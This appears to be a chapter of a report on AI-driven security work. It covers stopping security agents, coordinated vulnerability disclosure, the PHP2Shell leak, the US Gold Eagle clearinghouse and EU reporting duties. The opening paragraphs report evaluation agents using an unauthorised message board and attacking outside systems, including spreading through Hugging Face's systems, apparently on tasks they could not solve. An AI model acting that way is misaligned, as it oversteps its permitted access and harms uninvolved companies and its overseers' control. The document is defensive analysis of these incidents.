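Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. A defender can create similar pressure by demanding a proof of concept for every finding, because some findings are false and can't be exploited. Letting the agent answer "unproven" is better for both safety and accuracy.

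People had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team fixed some of the problems and the tests resumed. OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19, a week after the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

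Anyone running a security agent should therefore decide in advance what will stop it and who can order a stop. An attempt to reach an unapproved address could stop the run automatically, and the person on call could restart it only after finding out what happened. This will interrupt some harmless scans, but having to restart from a snapshot is a much smaller problem than breaking into another company's systems.

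The risk from an ordinary scan is probably much lower than in OpenAI's tests, which mainly involved an unreleased research model and had agents work for unusually long periods. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using its normal product instructions and supporting software cut the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. But researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Defenders can't retrain a commercial model, so they have to rely on its developer to do that and limit what the agent can reach.

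## Disclosing flaws and getting them patched

An engineer who finds a flaw in someone else's software usually depends on its maker to release a patch and on its users to install it. Until they do, anyone else who learns about the flaw can exploit it. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a fix is released or a deadline passes.

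### From private report to publication

Suppose a small company makes the over-reading server and the engineer is one of its customers. The engineer writes to the company's security contact, describes the missing length check and explains how to trigger the over-read. The company acknowledges the report, tries this on its own copy of the server, and agrees on a publication date with the engineer. It then tests a patch, gets a CVE number, and releases the patch with an advisory, a notice listing the affected versions and what users should do.

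The deadline matters because a delay mostly harms customers. If the engineer promised to keep quiet indefinitely, the company could ignore the flaw for years. But publishing at once would reveal the flaw to attackers before anyone could patch it.

Two international standards describe how a company should handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the company's dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work of confirming the flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's Fable 5 report, helped write both. Neither standard sets a fixed deadline, so the people who find flaws choose their own.

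Inside Privacy reports that security agencies from the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan issued joint guidance in July 2026 on running a disclosure programme. According to CPO Magazine, the guidance advises organisations to state what a report should contain, including any proof of concept they want. It also recommends promising good-faith researchers that they won't face hacking charges, and telling them how long they must keep a flaw secret.

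CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, can step in when a maker doesn't answer. It also helps when a flaw affects many makers, because one company that patches early can expose the other makers' customers. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

All three companies report flaws that their models find in other people's software. Their published policies differ most on deadlines.

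| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days, or less if attackers are using the flaw | No fixed deadline by default | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw |
| Technical details after a patch | Usually about 45 days later | No fixed period | Usually 30 days later |
| Human review before reporting | Yes, though often not by an outside firm | Yes, in its open-source programme | Yes, for Big Sleep, its bug-finding agent |
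| What comes with the report | Evidence of the flaw and, where possible, a suggested patch | Proofs of concept for those who need them, and some patches | An input that reproduces the flaw, and some patches |

OpenAI said in 2025 that it had left its disclosure deadlines open because AI would find more complex flaws, which could take longer to fix. Open deadlines help a volunteer who needs five months to fix a difficult flaw, but they give a careless company less reason to hurry.

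Google gives less time but warns the public earlier. Since July 2025, its Project Zero team has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls, without describing the flaw. This is meant to alert companies that build the product into their own, so that they are ready to pass on the patch. OpenAI is more cautious, writing in October that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Naming the product is probably riskier now that attackers can have an AI agent search it for flaws.

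### More reports than maintainers can handle

The early complaint about AI-written bug reports was that they were wrong. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports described real vulnerabilities and that about 20% seemed to be AI-generated junk. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

Reports have since become more accurate. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, called the worry about validating them "probably a bit outdated" in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). He was talking about organisations that have learned to use Mythos and similar models well, so volunteers may still get many junk reports from others.

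Accurate reports also take time to deal with. Between late May and early November 2026, Anthropic alone reported roughly 150 flaws a week in open-source software, while its count of patches grew by only about 23 a week.

A queue like this can make deadlines meaningless. For example, a hypothetical project receives 20 accurate reports a week and can handle five. After five weeks, 75 reports are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait 15 weeks, well past a 90-day deadline. The maintainers would then miss every deadline however hard they worked, and publishing the flaws on schedule would mostly harm their users.

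OpenAI tries to avoid this in a programme for open-source maintainers that it runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. In its June announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI promised that security engineers would review the findings and help with the patches. Trail of Bits reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that in its first week the programme found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. A pull request leaves the maintainer less to do than a bug report alone, but someone still has to check that the change is right.

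Finders can also help by sending fewer reports. Anthropic warns that developers who receive too many duplicates, or bugs whose severity is overstated, may stop reading reports, including urgent ones. Open-source maintainers are especially exposed because many users scan the same code and report what they find.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best public test of disclosure in this new situation involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known. Attackers could use the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, to run their own code on a web server.

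OpenAI says that the security firm Calif found one of the two PHP flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, dates Calif's discovery to August. OpenAI's October account of the response, *Patch the Planet*, describes two months of work in which PHP's maintainers led the repairs while Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections.

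PHP's team planned to release the patches at 2 p.m. GMT on October 21. The day before, a user of the Hacker News forum posted the CVE numbers. According to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, the user also wrote that the flaws let attackers take over servers and affected versions as old as PHP 5. The user got some details wrong, including the release date and the severity, which the post listed as 10 instead of the PHP team's 9.2. A researcher then used PHP's public test builds to work out the likely numbers of the fixed versions.

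The post may not have started the attacks. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches and about three days before the post. Someone could have found a flaw independently, as Wiz did, or heard about it from one of the organisations preparing for the release. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before PHP released the patches, and that proofs of concept had emerged by then.

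Such leaks are older than AI. Moussouris compares PHP2Shell to a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system. In 2008, Kaminsky got many software makers to release patches on the same day and asked other researchers to hold back the details for a month, but the details leaked in about two weeks. Secrets are hard to keep when dozens of organisations need to know them, and an attacker with a strong model now needs much less information to build an exploit.

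After the PHP case, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use frontier models to look for ways around it. They then give early notice to affected organisations, such as hosting companies or makers of web filters. Next they involve governments, tell more operators once the plans are settled, and keep helping after the patch is out. Maintainers decide who gets early notice based on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. The group would reconsider the timing if the flaw leaks, if attackers start using it, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk.

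### The race after a patch

A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of the over-reading server will see that the maker added a length check, and can guess that a false length works on the old version. If the source code is secret, they have to compare the compiled programs, which is harder, but specialists have done it for decades. Models make the comparison faster, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to write exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes.

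Open-source projects often add a fix to their public code before they release a version that includes it, which can reveal the flaw before users have an update to install. OpenAI lists such a patch among the reasons to change the disclosure timetable. Maintainers could disguise the fix as routine maintenance, but a model can examine every change in a project, and users who don't know that a change fixes a security flaw have no reason to update quickly.

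Users are often slow to patch flaws even when they know about them. Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by seven days on average. Mandiant's average can only include flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean every new flaw is attacked before it is patched. For exploited flaws, though, a faster patch would often have come too late.

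The PHP release shows why installation takes so long. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package, and how to check that it was installed. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reports that US agencies had until Thursday, October 29, eight days after the release, to patch. PHP's patches covered versions 8.2 to 8.5. If the leaked post was right about PHP 5, the patches also revealed to attackers a flaw in much older versions that no longer get official fixes.

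All this makes a 90-day deadline riskier. If someone else has a 1% chance of finding the same flaw each week, the chance that it is found within 90 days is about 12%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10%, the 90-day chance rises to about 74%, and cutting the deadline to 45 days only lowers it to about 49%. A shorter deadline also leaves less time to test the patch, and a rushed patch may block one way of triggering the flaw but miss another.

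Delaying the technical details after a patch is released now protects users less, because a capable attacker can work them out from the patch. The delay still slows down attackers who have neither the skill nor a strong enough model, but it also hinders defenders, who need some of the same details to check whether their own systems are exposed. A sensible compromise is to publish clear advice and ways to detect attacks immediately, and hold back only the working exploit.

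### Whether to send an exploit with the report

An AI-written exploit can save a maintainer hours, because they can run it on a test copy and see the result instead of working out from the report what the suspected flaw is and how to trigger it. One team told Anthropic, which had worked with it, that "the PoC [proof of concept] is the validation". If exploits let the maintainers in the queue example check 20 reports a week instead of five, the queue would stop growing.

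Exploits also help identify duplicate reports. Anthropic suggests testing whether the patch for one finding stops the exploits for others. If it does, the findings probably have the same cause. The maintainer can also keep the exploit's trigger as a regression test.

The main argument against sending exploits is that they leak. Several volunteers may share a small project's security mailbox, and one of them may reuse an old password. If the flaw is in a shared library, the reporter may have to tell dozens of companies, and a thief needs to steal the exploit from only one of them. Maintainers also have to be careful about running a stranger's code, which could do more than trigger the flaw.

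Withholding the exploit protects users only if attackers can't easily write their own. It hardly helps with the over-reading server, because an attacker who reads "the length isn't checked" knows what to send. It helps more when a flaw takes several difficult steps to exploit, such as one that lets code escape a browser's sandbox. Copying an exploit for that kind of flaw could save an attacker weeks, or give them one that only the best models can write.

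Maintainers should therefore normally get the smallest trigger that proves the flaw, over a secure channel and with instructions for a test environment. The finder can withhold a reliable exploit unless the maintainer needs it to judge the severity or test the patch. Other organisations mostly need different information. A company that filters web traffic, for example, has to recognise the attack but may not have to reproduce it. OpenAI's plan similarly gives each participant what its job requires, from signs of an attack in network logs to a working exploit.

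The safeguards on AI models also affect this choice. Public Astra refuses to write proofs of concept, so a volunteer without vetted access can use it to find a flaw but has to prove the flaw some other way. Some volunteers will send the report without proof, leaving the maintainer to check it. Fable 5.1 should cause less of this extra work, because its rule lets ordinary users get some inputs that demonstrate a known flaw.

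OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should use an exploit to install patches on systems they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. This seems defensible in principle if the owner agrees, though a mistake could break thousands of machines at once.

### Gold Eagle

The US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, to help handle the large number of software flaws that AI is finding. President Trump had ordered it on June 2 in Executive Order 14409, which also asked developers to show the government their strongest models. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

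Reports enter through VINCE, a platform for coordinating disclosures that CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon runs. Software then removes duplicates and ranks the findings, and CERT/CC can pass the important ones to the makers of the affected products. A White House official told The Record that engineers from industry and government would also help fix the flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes, and that CISA wants people to keep using VINCE for ordinary reports.

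Taking part in Gold Eagle is voluntary. Lorenc doubts that anyone will report flaws there first, but thinks it could help with those that need national coordination. It also competes with industry projects, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter about Fable 5, sees no need for the government to step in and would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reports another departure in October.

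Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse that checks findings, merges duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she warns that CERT/CC doesn't have enough funded analysts, and in a July post she compared a disclosure programme that can't process its reports to "an organism without a digestive system". This seems the most serious objection, because Gold Eagle is supposed to solve a shortage of people to check and fix flaws. She also worries that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. The government could reduce that risk by storing less, for instance by deleting exploits once a maker has confirmed the flaw.

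Companies also have legal worries, and they have the most to lose when they report flaws in their own products that they haven't fixed yet. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share threat information some protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and the White House official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley advises companies that are unsure of the law's protection to look for protection in the contract terms for taking part. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Shane Barney, a former government security chief, as saying there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report.

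There is little evidence so far of what Gold Eagle has achieved. At its launch, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. In August, Moussouris called for the government to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. The PHP response involved CISA and the National Cyber Director, who both have a part in Gold Eagle, but Zorz's account of the response doesn't mention the clearinghouse. Useful figures would include how long reports wait for an analyst and how many lead to a patch.

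### The European Union's reporting duties

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

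The duty is much narrower than Gold Eagle's remit. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. An engineer who runs an AI-written exploit on a test server therefore doesn't trigger a report, and neither do the thousands of flaws that models find before anyone attacks them. The company's 72-hour notice has to describe the general nature of the exploit but doesn't have to include a working copy.

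However, the 24 hours can run out before a patch exists. Security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that governments would end up holding information about many unpatched flaws, which hackers could steal or intelligence agencies could use. The final law lets the national team delay passing a report to other countries for good security reasons, which reduces the number of copies but doesn't remove the danger. The duty to report could also conflict with an agreement to keep a flaw secret. For example, if a company whose product included PHP had learned of a successful attack on October 17, it would have had to warn the authorities days before the patches were ready.

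Volunteers who write open-source software without selling it are mostly outside the Act, but companies that use their code are covered and will want fixes quickly. From December 2027, a company that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product will have to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has already written.
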